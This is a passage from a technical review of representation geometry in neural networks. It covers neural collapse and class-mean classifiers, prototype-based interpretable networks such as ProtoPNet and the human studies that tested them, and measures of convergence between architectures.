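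The angle between the means follows from the fact that the centred means add up to zero. With $K$ classes, means of length $r$ and an angle $\theta$ between each pair,

$$0 = \Bigl\|\sum_c m_c\Bigr\|^2 = K r^2 + K(K-1)\, r^2 \cos\theta, \qquad \cos\theta = -\frac{1}{K-1}$$

With three classes, the cosine between any two class means is −0.5, so the means form an equilateral triangle. With four classes, the cosine is about −0.33 and the means form a regular tetrahedron. With the thousand classes of ImageNet, the cosine is about −0.001, an angle barely wider than 90 degrees. The arrangement needs at least $K - 1$ dimensions for $K$ classes.

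The same algebra makes the average cosine between class means, a popular measurement, uninformative as a test of collapse. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, points out that if centred means have equal lengths, this average is always −1/(K − 1), even when the angles differ. For the four seasons on a circle, neighbouring seasons have a cosine of 0 and opposite ones a cosine of −1, so the six pairs average −1/3, as in a tetrahedron, although the seasons form a flat square. This invalidates some published evidence for collapse, including some in an earlier version of Abrahao's paper.

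The spread of the cosines is the better evidence. Papyan and colleagues measured it and found that the angles between different pairs of classes became more alike during training. When there are many classes, the spread has to fall well below 0.022 to be distinguishable from chance, because random directions in a large ResNet's last layer already have cosines of only about that size.

### Where collapse occurs

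Papyan and colleagues trained three families of convolutional networks (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet. They used equal numbers of examples per class, the standard cross-entropy loss and 300 to 350 passes through the data. They did not artificially vary the training images, which makes it easier for a network to fit them all.

Most proofs of collapse use a simplified model that treats the representation of each training image as a free variable, as if training could move it anywhere. With balanced classes, enough dimensions and suitable penalties on size, the collapsed arrangement is optimal in this model. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, object that the model leaves out the input images. They also cite an experiment with random labels which suggests that collapse can occur whatever the input. If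 so, a network could form a perfect prototype for an arbitrary mixture of owls, trucks and teapots, and the collapsed mean of a class is no evidence that its members have anything in common. More recent theory includes the network. According to Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension*, Súkeník and colleagues proved in 2025 that collapse is optimal in regularised ResNets and transformers.

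Ordinary training may still not reach the optimum. In *Neural Collapse by Design*, Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the freedom to rescale weights and activations. A weight of 2 and an activation of 3 contribute 6 to a class score, and so do a weight of 1 and an activation of 6. But the second pair reduces the usual penalty on squared weights from 4 to 1, so training can reduce the total loss without making the angles more equal. Koromilas and colleagues removed this freedom by fixing the lengths of the weight and activation vectors, and changed the loss to compare each class with more examples at once. On four datasets, including ImageNet, their networks came within 5% of perfect collapse and were more accurate than networks trained in the usual way. Papyan and colleagues described a trend toward collapse, while Koromilas and colleagues judged how close networks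 get to it, so the findings don't conflict.

Whether collapse helps with new images is less clear. Papyan and colleagues found that test accuracy and robustness improved during the terminal phase. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet18 trained on the small images of CIFAR-10 collapsed on its training images but not on test images. In several other settings, stronger collapse in training went with worse performance on test images or new tasks. Galanti and colleagues, however, found that collapse carried over to test images and new classes. Collapse may not have caused the improvement that Papyan and colleagues found, since the two merely occurred in the same phase of training, and the opposite correlations in other settings make a simple causal link unlikely.

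### Class means without collapse

Many current models have never gone through collapse, because they learn without class labels or stop training early. Avidan and colleagues tested how well class means work for such models, mainly DINOv3, which learned from pictures without labels. On average, the residual of an ImageNet picture (its offset from the class mean) is 1.5 times as long as the class mean.

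Their classifier needs no training. It scales the mean representation of each class to length 1 and assigns a picture to the class whose scaled mean has the largest dot product with the picture's representation. To avoid an unfair advantage, it leaves each picture out of its own class mean when classifying it. Its accuracy averaged 85.5% over the 1,000 classes.

Avidan and colleagues then changed the residuals in two ways. In the rotation test, they drew a random rotation for each class and applied it to all of that class's residuals. Each cloud kept its centre, size and internal shape but extended in random directions. Accuracy rose to 100%. In the inflation test, they multiplied the residuals by larger and larger factors, until the class mean contributed almost nothing to any representation. Accuracy fell but levelled off at 39.2%, compared with 0.1% for guessing. When they rotated the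 residuals before inflating them, accuracy fell to 0.1%.

The inflation result is possible because the pictures of a class vary strongly along the direction of their own mean. The residuals of a class average to zero, so some point along the class mean and others point away from it. However much the residuals are inflated, pictures whose residuals point along the mean still get a high score for the right class, while the others get a low one. Even with perfect alignment, accuracy would therefore level off at roughly half, so 39.2% is high. In 93% of classes, the residuals varied more along their own class mean than along any other class mean. The classifier averaged 87.4% accuracy on these classes and 60.1% on the rest.

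This pattern may arise because pictures differ in how strongly they show the features of their class, much as robins are more typical birds than ostriches. Differences in the overall length of the representations could also produce some of it. Comparing the pattern with people's ratings of typicality would help distinguish the two explanations.

### What the rotation test proves

The errors of this classifier come from a competition between two scores. Measure everything in units of the length of the true class mean, and let $g$ be the cosine between that mean and the mean of a rival class. The true class beats the rival when

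$$(1 - g) + R\,(\sigma_k s_k - \sigma_r s_r) > 0$$

Here $R$ is the class radius, and $\sigma_k$ and $\sigma_r$ are the typical shares of a residual's length that lie along the true mean and the rival mean, respectively. $s_k$ and $s_r$ describe an individual picture, in standard deviations from the class average.

For DINOv3 and the strongest rival of each class, the averages are roughly $R = 1.5$, $g = 0.29$, $\sigma_k = 0.24$ and $\sigma_r = 0.12$. The left side is then $0.71 + 0.36\,s_k - 0.18\,s_r$. For a picture that scores 1.5 standard deviations below average for its own class and 1.2 above average for the rival, the left side is −0.05, so the classifier gets it wrong.

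DINOv3 has 4,096 dimensions, so a randomly rotated residual typically has only $1/\sqrt{4096} = 1/64$ of its length along any given mean. Both coefficients therefore drop to $1.5/64$, or about 0.023. For the same picture, the left side becomes about 0.65, and no plausible values of $s_k$ and $s_r$ would make it negative. In a simplified model with random directions, errors appear only when the radius reaches about 20.

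High dimension alone therefore explains why accuracy rises to 100% after rotation. Even if two class means had a cosine of 0.9, the rotated clouds would almost never overlap enough to cause an error, so the test doesn't show that the means are well spread. It also doesn't offer a way to improve the network, because choosing the right rotation for a picture requires already knowing its class.

As a null comparison, a cloud of residuals of the same size but with random directions would cause no errors, so the actual errors depend on the residuals' directions, not their lengths. Some version of this has to be true for a classifier that uses only dot products with class means, because a residual can affect its answers only through those dot products. The size of the effect is more informative. The residuals lie along the strongest rival's mean about eight times as much as chance would give (0.12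 against 0.016).

Avidan and colleagues call this evidence causal, which is correct for their own classifier. But they did not run the rotated representations through any later layer of DINOv3, so the test does not show whether a network compares its representations with class means.

They also conclude that overlap between the class means matters little, because randomising the means as well made almost no further difference. But they randomised the means only after the rotation, when the variation that makes overlap harmful was already gone. In the formula above, a larger $g$ directly reduces the margin. From the smallest to the largest DINOv3 transformer, $g$ for the strongest rival fell from 0.57 to 0.29 while accuracy rose from 70.6% to 85.5%, which suggests that overlap matters with real residuals.

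Other models show the same pattern, with large differences in the inflation test. The language tasks use 320 common words from simple children's stories, and the classes are the words to predict.

| Model and task | Class means only | Residuals rotated | Residuals inflated without limit | Rivals that account for 90% of pictures, sounds or words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, pictures | 85.5% | 100% | 39.2% | 14.4 |
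| CLIP, pictures | 79.2% | 99.9% | 7.7% | 13.9 |
| CED, sounds | 62.8% | 100% | 6.2% | 11.3 |
| RoBERTa-large, masked words | 76.7% | 100% | 12.0% | 13.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, next words | 55.0% | 100% | 10.1% | 31.7 |

In the Qwen3 family of language models, accuracy rose from 41% to 57% between the smallest and the largest model, although the average class radius also grew, from 1.98 to 2.20. Tighter classes therefore do not explain why larger models are more accurate. The larger models had less variation in the direction of the mean of the strongest competing class.

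### A few related rivals

In a fully collapsed network, every class is equally far from every other, so no pair should be easier to confuse than another. In DINOv3, however, each class competes mainly with a few others. On average, a single class was the strongest competitor for more than half of the pictures in a given class, and about 14 of the 999 possible competitors accounted for the strongest competitor in 90% of them. When a classifier had to distinguish each class only from its six strongest competitors, its accuracy was within 3% of its accuracy on all 1,000 classes.

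The rivals are mostly related to the class in meaning or appearance. The strongest rivals of leopards are snow leopards, jaguars and cheetahs, and those of flutes are panpipes and oboes. Some rivals are part of the setting, such as "stage" for flutes and "plate" for king crabs. It is debatable whether these count as errors, since a photograph of a king crab on a plate does contain a plate. In Qwen3-32B, the strongest rivals of "cake" include "delicious", "cookie" and "food", a mix of words for similar things and words that occur in similar contexts.

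Avidan and colleagues identified these rivals by how much the residuals vary along each class mean, which worked better than choosing the classes with the closest means. The residuals of leopards therefore contain information about jaguars that the positions of the two prototypes do not fully give, and treating the variation as noise would discard that information.

With 20 rivals per class, a longer version of the formula predicts the classifier's accuracy on each class. For DINOv3, the predictions correlated at 0.95 with the actual accuracies. The predictions were initially too high because extreme values of $s_k$ and $s_r$ are more common than in a normal distribution. Avidan and colleagues corrected this by increasing all the radii by a factor fitted once per model (1.32 for DINOv3).

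### Subclasses inside a collapsed class

Variation within a class might be meaningful in DINOv3 only because its representations never collapsed. Yang and colleagues tested whether such variation is also meaningful in a network whose representations do collapse. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five mismatched pairs, such as airplanes with dogs and cats with ships, and trained a ResNet-18 on only the five merged labels. By the standard measures, its representations collapsed into five points.

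Up close, each of the five points consisted of two small clusters, one for each original class. To measure how well the original classes could still be told apart, Yang and colleagues split every merged class into two clusters without using the original labels, then trained a linear probe to predict the clusters. On test images, the probe recovered the original ten classes with over 93% accuracy, about as well as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. The clusters were still visible after 1,000 passes through the data.

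This is consistent with the measurements of collapse, which compare the variation within a class to the distance between classes. Variation that is small by this measure can still have structure. Suppose two merged classes lie 100 units apart, and inside one of them airplanes and dogs form tight clusters 1 unit apart. That class has collapsed, since its width is about a hundredth of the distance to the other class, but a probe can still easily separate airplanes from dogs.

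The images shape the representations before the labels do. Early in training, the representations formed ten clusters that matched the original classes, and clusters that shared a merged label moved closer together only later. When Yang and colleagues instead split every class at random into two labels, the representations again formed ten clusters first and then twenty.

Airplanes and dogs look nothing alike, so they are easy to separate even when they share a label. Owls and hawks with a shared label might be much harder. The surviving clusters can be recovered better than chance, but the network does not depend on them for classification, because airplanes and dogs have the same correct answer. The clusters would matter to someone who reuses the representation for another task.

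### Why language models do not collapse

A language model is also a classifier, since it predicts the next token from its vocabulary, but it meets almost none of the conditions under which collapse occurs. Some tokens are far more frequent than others. Equal angles between classes also require almost one dimension per class, and Abrahao counted 24,000 to 26,000 tokens common enough to measure, which is 12 to 34 times the number of dimensions in the models studied.

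The most important difference is that text allows many correct continuations. The word "table" can follow both "multiplication" and "She put the cup on the". Hardly anything else could follow the first, whereas "floor" and "shelf" would also fit the second. A model that gave both contexts the same representation would have to predict the same probabilities after each, so complete collapse would make its predictions worse.

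In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) applied the measures of collapse to language models. According to Abrahao, they found that the representations of contexts with the same next token move closer together but never collapse completely. A natural interpretation was that the collapse was unfinished and that larger models or longer training might complete it.

Abrahao argues that it can't be completed. The study covers 14 models from three families, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It groups contexts by the token that actually came next, and groups those tokens into ten categories according to their mean representations. The total variance then splits exactly into three parts:

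- Differences between contexts that precede the same token make up 79–91%.
- Differences between the mean representations of tokens in the same category make up 4–13%.
- Differences between the categories make up 4–12%.

One model, GPT-2 XL, falls outside these ranges because its class means are nearly in line with one another. The shares show no consistent trend with model size, and so no sign that larger models are closer to collapse.

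The theoretical part is a lower limit on how tightly representations can cluster. Take a category with two tokens, *a* and *b*. The probability $q$ that the model gives to *a*, once it has settled on the category, depends on the representation $h$ only through $u \cdot h$, where $u$ is the difference between the output vectors of the two tokens. If $h$ were the same in every context, $q$ would be too. Abrahao proves that

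$$D \ge \frac{16\,\bar q\,(1 - \bar q)}{\|u\|^2}\; I$$

where $D$ is the average squared distance of the representations from their mean, $\bar q$ is the average of $q$, and $I$ is the amount of information that the context gives the model about the choice between *a* and *b*.

Suppose $q$ is 0.9 in half of the contexts and 0.1 in the other half. Then $\bar q = 0.5$ and $I$ is about 0.37 nats, so $D$ must be at least $1.47/\|u\|^2$. The true requirement is higher, at least $4.8/\|u\|^2$, because $u \cdot h$ has to move between about +2.2 and −2.2 to produce these probabilities. In 286 pairs of tokens from four models, the variance of $u \cdot h$ always exceeded the limit, typically by a factor of 21.

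"Forbidden" is a strong word for this result. The limit rules out complete collapse, but the limit shrinks as the output vectors move apart. A model with a large $\|u\|$ could therefore have very tight clusters. The proof covers only categories with two tokens, and Abrahao leaves the general case as a conjecture.

The measurements also support only part of the paper's claim that the variance within classes is stored information. Categories in which the choice of token depends more on context had more widely spread token means, with a correlation of 0.755 after allowing for category size and other factors. But differences between token means account for at most 13% of the variance, and the total variance within a category had no consistent relation to $I$. The largest share of the variance is between contexts that precede the same token. This share probably holds information about the context,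 as the "table" example suggests, but the correlation is not evidence for that.

### Semantic structure during training

If collapse treats all classes alike, a network that reaches collapse must lose the similarity between "cake" and "cookie". Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, followed this process in small transformers trained on artificial languages. They chose languages in which every input has exactly one correct answer because long passages of real text almost never repeat, so each of them also appears in training with only one next token.

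In the simplest language, an input consists of a meaningless number, a shade of colour and a variety of shape. For example, the answer to "768, dark red, small circle" is "red circle", one of eight possible answers. The labels don't make "red circle" any closer to "red square" than to "blue star". Zhao and colleagues tested two predictions against the similarities between all 800 inputs. The semantic prediction is that similarity depends on how many attributes two inputs share, while the collapse prediction is that it depends only on whether they have the same answer.

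After about 30 passes through the data, the representations matched the semantic prediction closely, in some models almost perfectly. By 10,000 passes they had moved towards collapse. Both predictions treat two inputs with the same answer as similar, which could have made the predictions harder to tell apart, but the early semantic pattern remained when Zhao and colleagues excluded those pairs. The largest models showed both stages most strongly, so the semantic stage is not caused by limited capacity.

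A simpler model without attention suggests why the similarity arises. It represents an input as the sum of one vector per token. "Dark red" occurs in inputs for both red circles and red squares, so each adjustment to its vector moves both groups together, and the labels separate them only later. In this model, the final collapse depends on rescaling every representation to the same length; otherwise, the semantic arrangement remains at the end of training.

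The result was less complete for a grammar with nested phrases, whose semantic categories were still faintly visible at the end of training, especially in models with few dimensions.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the subclasses Yang and colleagues found were also temporary. They may be right, but those clusters remained after 1,000 passes through the training data, and nobody has shown that they would disappear with more. What happens in real language models is even less certain, because they usually see most of their training text only once or a few times.

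Abrahao measured the share of variance between categories in saved copies of the Pythia models from different points in training. The share rose suddenly between steps 32 and 64, peaked at 15–21% within the first thousand steps and later fell to about 6%. This fall looks like the start of the decline in the artificial languages. In four of six model sizes, however, the share then grew again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. In OLMo-2, a model from another family, it fell from 20% to 8%, then rose to 12%.

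The categories came from the final version of each model, which could make structure look stronger near the end of training. But OLMo-2 showed the same fall and recovery when the categories were parts of speech. Abrahao had also set four criteria for OLMo-2 in advance, and the results met three. The semantic structure of real models thus weakens but doesn't disappear, at least over the training lengths developers use.

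### Where class means are enough

Class means can classify well without any collapse. Avidan and colleagues compared class means with a linear classifier trained on 90% of the data and tested on the rest. For three image networks trained with labels, including a ResNet-50, the trained classifier was at most 1.6 percentage points better, and for two of the networks it was slightly worse. The prototype view holds best for such networks, although these three had probably been trained on the same pictures.

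The view holds in part for models trained in other ways. The trained classifier beat class means by an average of 4.7 points across all the vision models, 8.8 for sound and a surprisingly small 6.3 for language models that predict the next word. Llama 3.1 8B gets only 55% of next words right with class means, but many of its errors occur because text can continue in many ways, which no classifier can resolve. For language models that fill in a masked word, the advantage was 12.1 points, and the two classifiers often did well on different words. Avidan and colleagues do not know what extra structure the trained classifier uses in these models.

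However, a language model must assign the right probabilities to all the possible next words, as well as identify the most likely one. Those probabilities depend on differences between contexts that are lost when a class is reduced to its mean.

The prototype view fails when the output is a quantity instead of a class. Andriopoulos and colleagues trained networks to produce continuous outputs, such as the forces at the joints of a simulated robot. In this setting, collapse means that the representations shrink to as many dimensions as there are outputs, and often to fewer. Across five robot tasks, the collapsed networks made larger errors on new data. For a running robot with six joints, the correct outputs varied in about 5.3 independent ways, but one collapsed network's representations varied in only 3.6. That network could no longer distinguish situations that call for different movements.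 A fixed set of prototypes would fit even worse, because it cannot represent values between the prototypes.

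## Networks designed to explain by prototypes

A class mean is a prototype that researchers find in a network after training. Koromilas and colleagues point to another in ordinary classifiers, where the weights that compute a class's score act as a learnable prototype of that class. Neither shows a user why the network labelled a particular photograph an owl. Some researchers have therefore designed networks that reach every answer by comparing parts of a picture with stored examples, which serve as prototypes, and that display those examples as the reason. Critics dispute whether people who look at the examples understand the answer any better.

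### How ProtoPNet classifies a bird

The best-known design is ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues introduced in *This Looks Like That* (2018) and trained on photographs of 200 bird species. Its convolutional layers turn each photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of positions, with a list of 128 to 512 numbers at each. Every species has ten prototypes. A prototype is a list of the same length, so the network can measure its distance to any position in the grid. The similarity between a photograph and a prototype $p$ is

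$$g_p = \max_{z}\; \log \frac{\|z - p\|^2 + 1}{\|z - p\|^2 + \varepsilon}$$

where $z$ runs over the 49 positions and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the score finite. The score is high if at least one position, anywhere in the picture, lies close to the prototype. A final layer multiplies the scores by weights and adds them up for each species.

Training has three stages, which can repeat:

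1. Gradient descent adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes. The loss penalises wrong labels, pulls at least one position in each photograph towards a prototype of the right species, and pushes the positions away from prototypes of other species. The final weights stay at 1 for a species' own prototypes and −0.5 for all others.
2. Projection replaces each prototype with the nearest position from a training photograph of the same species. The prototype is now an exact copy of something the network computed from a real photograph, and the region of that photograph with the highest similarity serves as its picture.
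3. A last optimisation adjusts the final weights and pushes the negative ones towards zero, so that a species wins on evidence for it and not on evidence against its rivals.

Suppose there are only two species with two prototypes each, $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001, and the photograph shows an owl. The distances here are invented:

| Prototype | Smallest squared distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Owl face | 0.02 | 3.9 |
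| Owl wing | 0.10 | 2.4 |
| Sparrow head | 1.00 | 0.7 |
| Sparrow wing | 0.25 | 1.6 |

With the weights of the first stage, the two scores are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{owl:} \quad & 3.9 + 2.4 - 0.5\,(0.7 + 1.6) \approx 5.2 \\
\text{sparrow:} \quad & 0.7 + 1.6 - 0.5\,(3.9 + 2.4) \approx -0.9
\end{aligned}$$

If the last stage reduces the negative weights to zero, the scores become 6.3 and 2.3. The explanation shows the owl's face beside the face of an owl from the training images, with 3.9 points, and its wing beside the wing of another training owl, with 2.4. In a real example from Chen and colleagues, a red-bellied woodpecker received 6.5 points for its head and 4.4 for its wing.

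Projection moves the prototypes, which could change the network's answers. Chen and colleagues proved that it does not change a correct answer if the prototypes move only slightly and the top two scores are far enough apart. The guarantee is loose, since with ten prototypes per species the gap between the scores must be at least $20 \ln 2$, or about 14. The measured accuracy is more reassuring, ranging across six base networks from 2.9 percentage points above the same network without prototypes to 3.5 points below.

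The 2025 survey *This looks like what?* gives three reasons why ProtoPNet counts as inherently interpretable: its decision layer is a simple linear model, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The first two follow from the design, but the third is an empirical claim, and most of the criticism concerns it.

### Prototypes at each level of a tree

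ProtoPNet's prototypes can show why a picture is classified as a capuchin rather than a gibbon, but not why it is classified as a primate or an animal. *Interpretable Image Recognition with Hierarchical Prototypes* (Hase, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gave each branching point of a category tree its own prototypes. The researchers fixed the tree in advance, using 15 ImageNet classes, whereas language models learn their category trees from text.

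For a photograph of a capuchin, one set of prototypes separates animals from vehicles and other broad classes, a second separates primates from other animals, and a third separates capuchins from gibbons and orangutans. The network multiplies the probabilities along the path. With invented values,

$$P(\text{capuchin}) = \underbrace{0.95}_{\text{animal}} \times \underbrace{0.90}_{\text{primate}} \times \underbrace{0.60}_{\text{capuchin}} \approx 0.51$$

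A user who only needs to know that the animal is a primate can stop at the second level, where the probability is 0.86. The explanation goes from broad to narrow, but the network does not classify the animal as a "primate" before classifying it as a "capuchin", because all the sets of prototypes are compared with the same grid of features.

The tree also lets the network assign broad categories to kinds of objects it wasn't trained on. It classified 61% of forklifts as vehicles although its training pictures contained none, and in the example Hase and colleagues show, the strongest evidence was a match with a wheel. Across all the unfamiliar classes, it chose the right category 62% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. A version without the tree reached 60%, so the main gain is in the explanations. Hase and colleagues supported the explanations with examples and with a check that a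 prototype's nearest neighbours usually belong to its class. This evidence doesn't show whether people find the explanations helpful.

### When the network and the viewer disagree about similarity

An explanation of the form "this looks like that" requires the network's measure of similarity to match the viewer's. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested whether images that are similar by the network's measure also look similar to people, and whether images that look similar to people are also similar by the network's measure.

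In one experiment, researchers searched for changes to parts of a photograph that would move a prototype's best match to an arbitrary place. They limited the changes to 8 of 255 brightness levels per pixel, too little for a person to notice. A prototype of a bird's head could then match a bird's stomach more strongly than it had matched the head, while the species label stayed correct. The search succeeded for at least one of the five strongest prototypes in 99.5% of 200 photographs with a ResNet-18 and in 93.0% with a ResNet-34. Such noise has to be crafted, so the result is weak evidence about everyday photographs, and ordinary classifiers have the same weakness.

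The other experiment is more worrying because nobody has to attack the network. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training photographs of 100 randomly chosen species as low-quality JPEG files and left the other 100 species alone. This could happen by accident when data come from two sources. A ResNet-18 version classified 80.2% of test photographs correctly when the same species were compressed, but only 44.8% when none were. The photographs of the other 100 species were identical in both tests, so accuracy fell only on the species that had been compressed in training. If accuracy on the others was about 80%, accuracy on the compressed species dropped to roughly 9%. The network had learned to use traces of compression that people barely notice. Its explanations still showed heads and wings, with no sign that the compression mattered.

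A classifier can be accurate even when the pictures shown as its prototypes are plainly wrong. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) replaced the prototypes of ProtoViT, a transformer-based successor to ProtoPNet, with patches from photographs of cars. The model still identified bird species with 85% accuracy. A prototype only has to be a point whose distances help to separate the species, and a car patch can be such a point.

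The highlighted region can also mislead about where the evidence came from, because a transformer's attention brings in information from the rest of the picture. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) therefore ran each highlighted region through the network alone. Accuracy fell from 82.9% to 42.6% for a ProtoPNet built on a small transformer, and from 82.5% to 0.7% for ProtoViT. Networks also do badly on unfamiliar inputs such as isolated fragments, but retraining the last layers on the fragments raised accuracy only to 54.3% and 15.4%. The choice of regions also matters, since ProtoViT reached 44.8% with object parts chosen by Tomczyk and colleagues' own method.

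They also did the reverse, covering the highlighted part and leaving the rest of the picture visible. On average, 84% of the evidence ProtoPNet had credited to the part remained. At that rate, covering the owl's face in the example would reduce its contribution only from 3.9 points to 3.3. The audit did not include the original ProtoPNet, which is convolutional. Its late positions also draw on large areas of the picture, but the transformer figures may not apply to it.

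### Tests on people

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four kinds of visual explanation on people recruited online, with 50 participants for each task and the species names hidden. In one task, participants judged from an explanation whether a single prediction was correct. With ProtoPNet, they accepted 73.2% of the correct predictions but also 53.6% of the wrong ones. If half the predictions were correct, these participants would be right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

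In another task, participants compared explanations for four species and picked the correct one. They succeeded 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet, well above the 25% expected from guessing, although this test included only photographs that the network had classified correctly. Participants who used Grad-CAM, which draws a heatmap for an ordinary network after it has made its decision, reached 71.2%. ProtoPNet's explanations had no advantage on this task from being part of the network's computation. Grad-CAM did worse than ProtoPNet on the first task, where participants accepted 67.2% of the wrong predictions it explained. Participants' own ratings of how similar the matched regions were did not correlate significantly with ProtoPNet's scores.

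Participants still valued the explanations. On average across all the methods, they said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate, depending on how much was at stake.

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, argue that HIVE's design was unfair to prototype networks because participants had to give fine-grained ratings of a vague quality, could not see the similarity scores, and saw regions marked with rectangles that could cover much more than the network had used. In their own tests, participants saw the exact outline of each region and made simpler choices, but still judged only 40.4% of ProtoPNet's matches to be similar. TesNet, the best of the five later designs, reached 43.0%. Participants found 95.2% of TesNet's prototypes acceptable when shown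 on their own, so the weakness lies more in the match between prototype and photograph than in the prototype itself.

Yet participants predicted ProtoPNet's decision 96.0% of the time. Davoodi and colleagues used only photographs for which the ten strongest prototypes were enough to reproduce the decision, and they showed each prototype's species number and relative score, so a participant could find the answer from the numbers alone. The final sum is easy to follow, as Chen and colleagues intended, but people often disagree with the similarities that go into it.

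### Repairs and newer tests

Designers have mostly responded by changing the networks. An early proposal, *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020), keeps ProtoPNet and adds an explanation to each prototype. Hoffmann and colleagues tried two changes to training. Adversarial training reduced the success of their search from 99.5% to 34.0% for the ResNet-18, but it also reduced accuracy from 75.8% to 56.3%. Compressing training pictures at random, regardless of species, made the scores far less erratic and reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs by at most two points, but it works only for a flaw that the designers already know about.

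PIP-Net, a later design, addresses similarity more directly. As Baniecki and Biecek describe it, training starts by making two altered versions of the same picture activate the same prototypes, so that features people would ignore have less influence. But PIP-Net does not tie each prototype to one training patch, and *ProtoQuant* (2026) argues that PIP-Net's prototypes therefore lack grounding. ProtoPDebug instead lets people correct the prototypes. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) argues that networks without such help may learn prototypes that capture recurring visual patterns but match no human concept, because nobody tells them which concepts to learn.

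Several prototypes of one species can also converge on the same region. If all ten owl prototypes show the face, the explanation lists one piece of evidence ten times. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) argues that the usual penalties fail to prevent this because the classification objective outweighs them, and proposes a strict geometric constraint instead.

Designers now measure some of these failures routinely. *OPAL* (2026) defines *consistency* as how reliably a prototype lands on the same annotated body part across test pictures, and *stability* as how well this survives small changes to the picture. It lists ProtoPNet at 28.3% for consistency and 56.7% for stability. Tomczyk and colleagues report 67.8% and 93.4% for their own network, but the comparison is rough because the set-ups differ, and their transformer version of ProtoPNet had a consistency of only 2.5%. Both measures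 check where a prototype lands, so the network trained on compressed photographs could score well on them if its prototypes landed on wings every time.

Tests on people have become more common too. *ProtoSSL* (2026), which applies prototypes to heart recordings, acknowledges that designers must measure for each model whether people see the similarity. Seven final-year medical students judged its explanations without knowing which model had produced them, but only for correct predictions, so the study could not show whether the explanations help people notice errors. *DisParQ* (2026) tested how well 120 people could predict a model's reasoning, using a task inspired by HIVE.

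The most favourable result comes from *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in which two groups of 25 people tried to predict what a program driving a simulated racing car would do. Prototypes helped people foresee its failures without raising their overall confidence. These prototypes were entire driving situations rather than parts of a picture, which may make them easier to compare.

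Tomczyk and colleagues go furthest in making the explanation exact. Their network, IsoPartFormer, encodes each part of a bird from that part's pixels alone, and credits evidence that depends on two parts together to the pair as a separate term. The contribution assigned to a part then predicts the effect of removing it better than in ProtoPNet, with a rank correlation of 0.94 compared with 0.17. IsoPartFormer is 0.7 percentage points less accurate on birds than the same network with full attention.

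In a pilot study with 33 people, however, participants picked the right species from four candidates in 43.4% of trials with IsoPartFormer, 40.4% with Grad-CAM and 39.4% with ProtoViT. With so few participants, these differences could easily be due to chance. Exact credit also wouldn't have exposed the compressed photographs, because the traces of compression lie inside the wing. Even if the wing received exactly the points it contributed, a person comparing it with the prototype would still attribute them to the plumage.

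## Whether the same structure appears across architectures

Most reports of a hierarchy, manifold or prototype describe one network or a few closely related ones. A structure that recurs in networks of different design probably reflects the data or the task more than the chance details of one training run. Two networks can have "the same structure" in the sense that they place the same inputs near each other, contain matching features, or have representations with the same shape, such as a tree, a loop or a set of class means.

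These claims are largely independent. A second network could represent the nine animals of the opening example with the sizes in each class on a straight line instead of an arch, and every animal would still have the same two nearest neighbours. Conversely, two networks could both arrange the months in a loop and agree on little else.

### Neighbours and dot products

The mutual nearest-neighbour score tests the claim about nearness. For each input, one lists its $k$ nearest neighbours in both networks and counts how many appear on both lists. The score is the average share. Take six animals, $k = 2$, and two invented networks that each place the animals along a single line:

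| | Position in A | Position in B | Nearest two in A | Nearest two in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owl | 0 | 0 | sparrow, robin | sparrow, robin | 2 |
| Sparrow | 1 | 4 | owl, robin | robin, owl | 2 |
| Robin | 3 | 5 | sparrow, owl | sparrow, trout | 1 |
| Trout | 10 | 9 | salmon, cod | robin, sparrow | 0 |
| Salmon | 11 | 30 | trout, cod | cod, trout | 2 |
| Cod | 13 | 31 | salmon, trout | salmon, trout | 2 |

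The lists share 9 of 12 entries, so the score is 0.75. The score doesn't include distances, so trout counts as a shared neighbour of salmon even though the two are 1 apart in A and 21 apart in B.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses the size of every relation. For each network, one subtracts the average representation and fills a table with the dot products between all pairs of inputs. If $K$ and $L$ are the two tables,

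$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

which is the cosine similarity between the tables, read as two long lists. With one dimension per network, this reduces to the squared correlation between the two columns of positions, here 0.78.

The two scores look similar but mean different things because their chance levels differ. Shuffling the names of the animals in B would give an average neighbour score of 0.4 and an average CKA of 0.2.

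### The case for convergence

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, whatever their architecture, training data or type of input.

The best evidence comes from comparing image models with language models. The image model receives a picture and the language model its caption, so the inputs share no pixels or words, and the training tasks also differ. Even so, better language models match image models more closely in which items they represent as neighbours. This is unlikely to be an accident of design. The most obvious link between a photograph of an owl and the sentence "an owl on a branch" is the owl, and Huh and colleagues accordingly attribute the convergence to a single reality behind all the data.

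Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,024 pictures and captions. They paired language models from three families with image models from five and, for each of the 204 combinations, recorded the highest score over all pairs of layers. Raw CKA and the raw neighbour score both rose with the language model's ability.

### What size adds to the score

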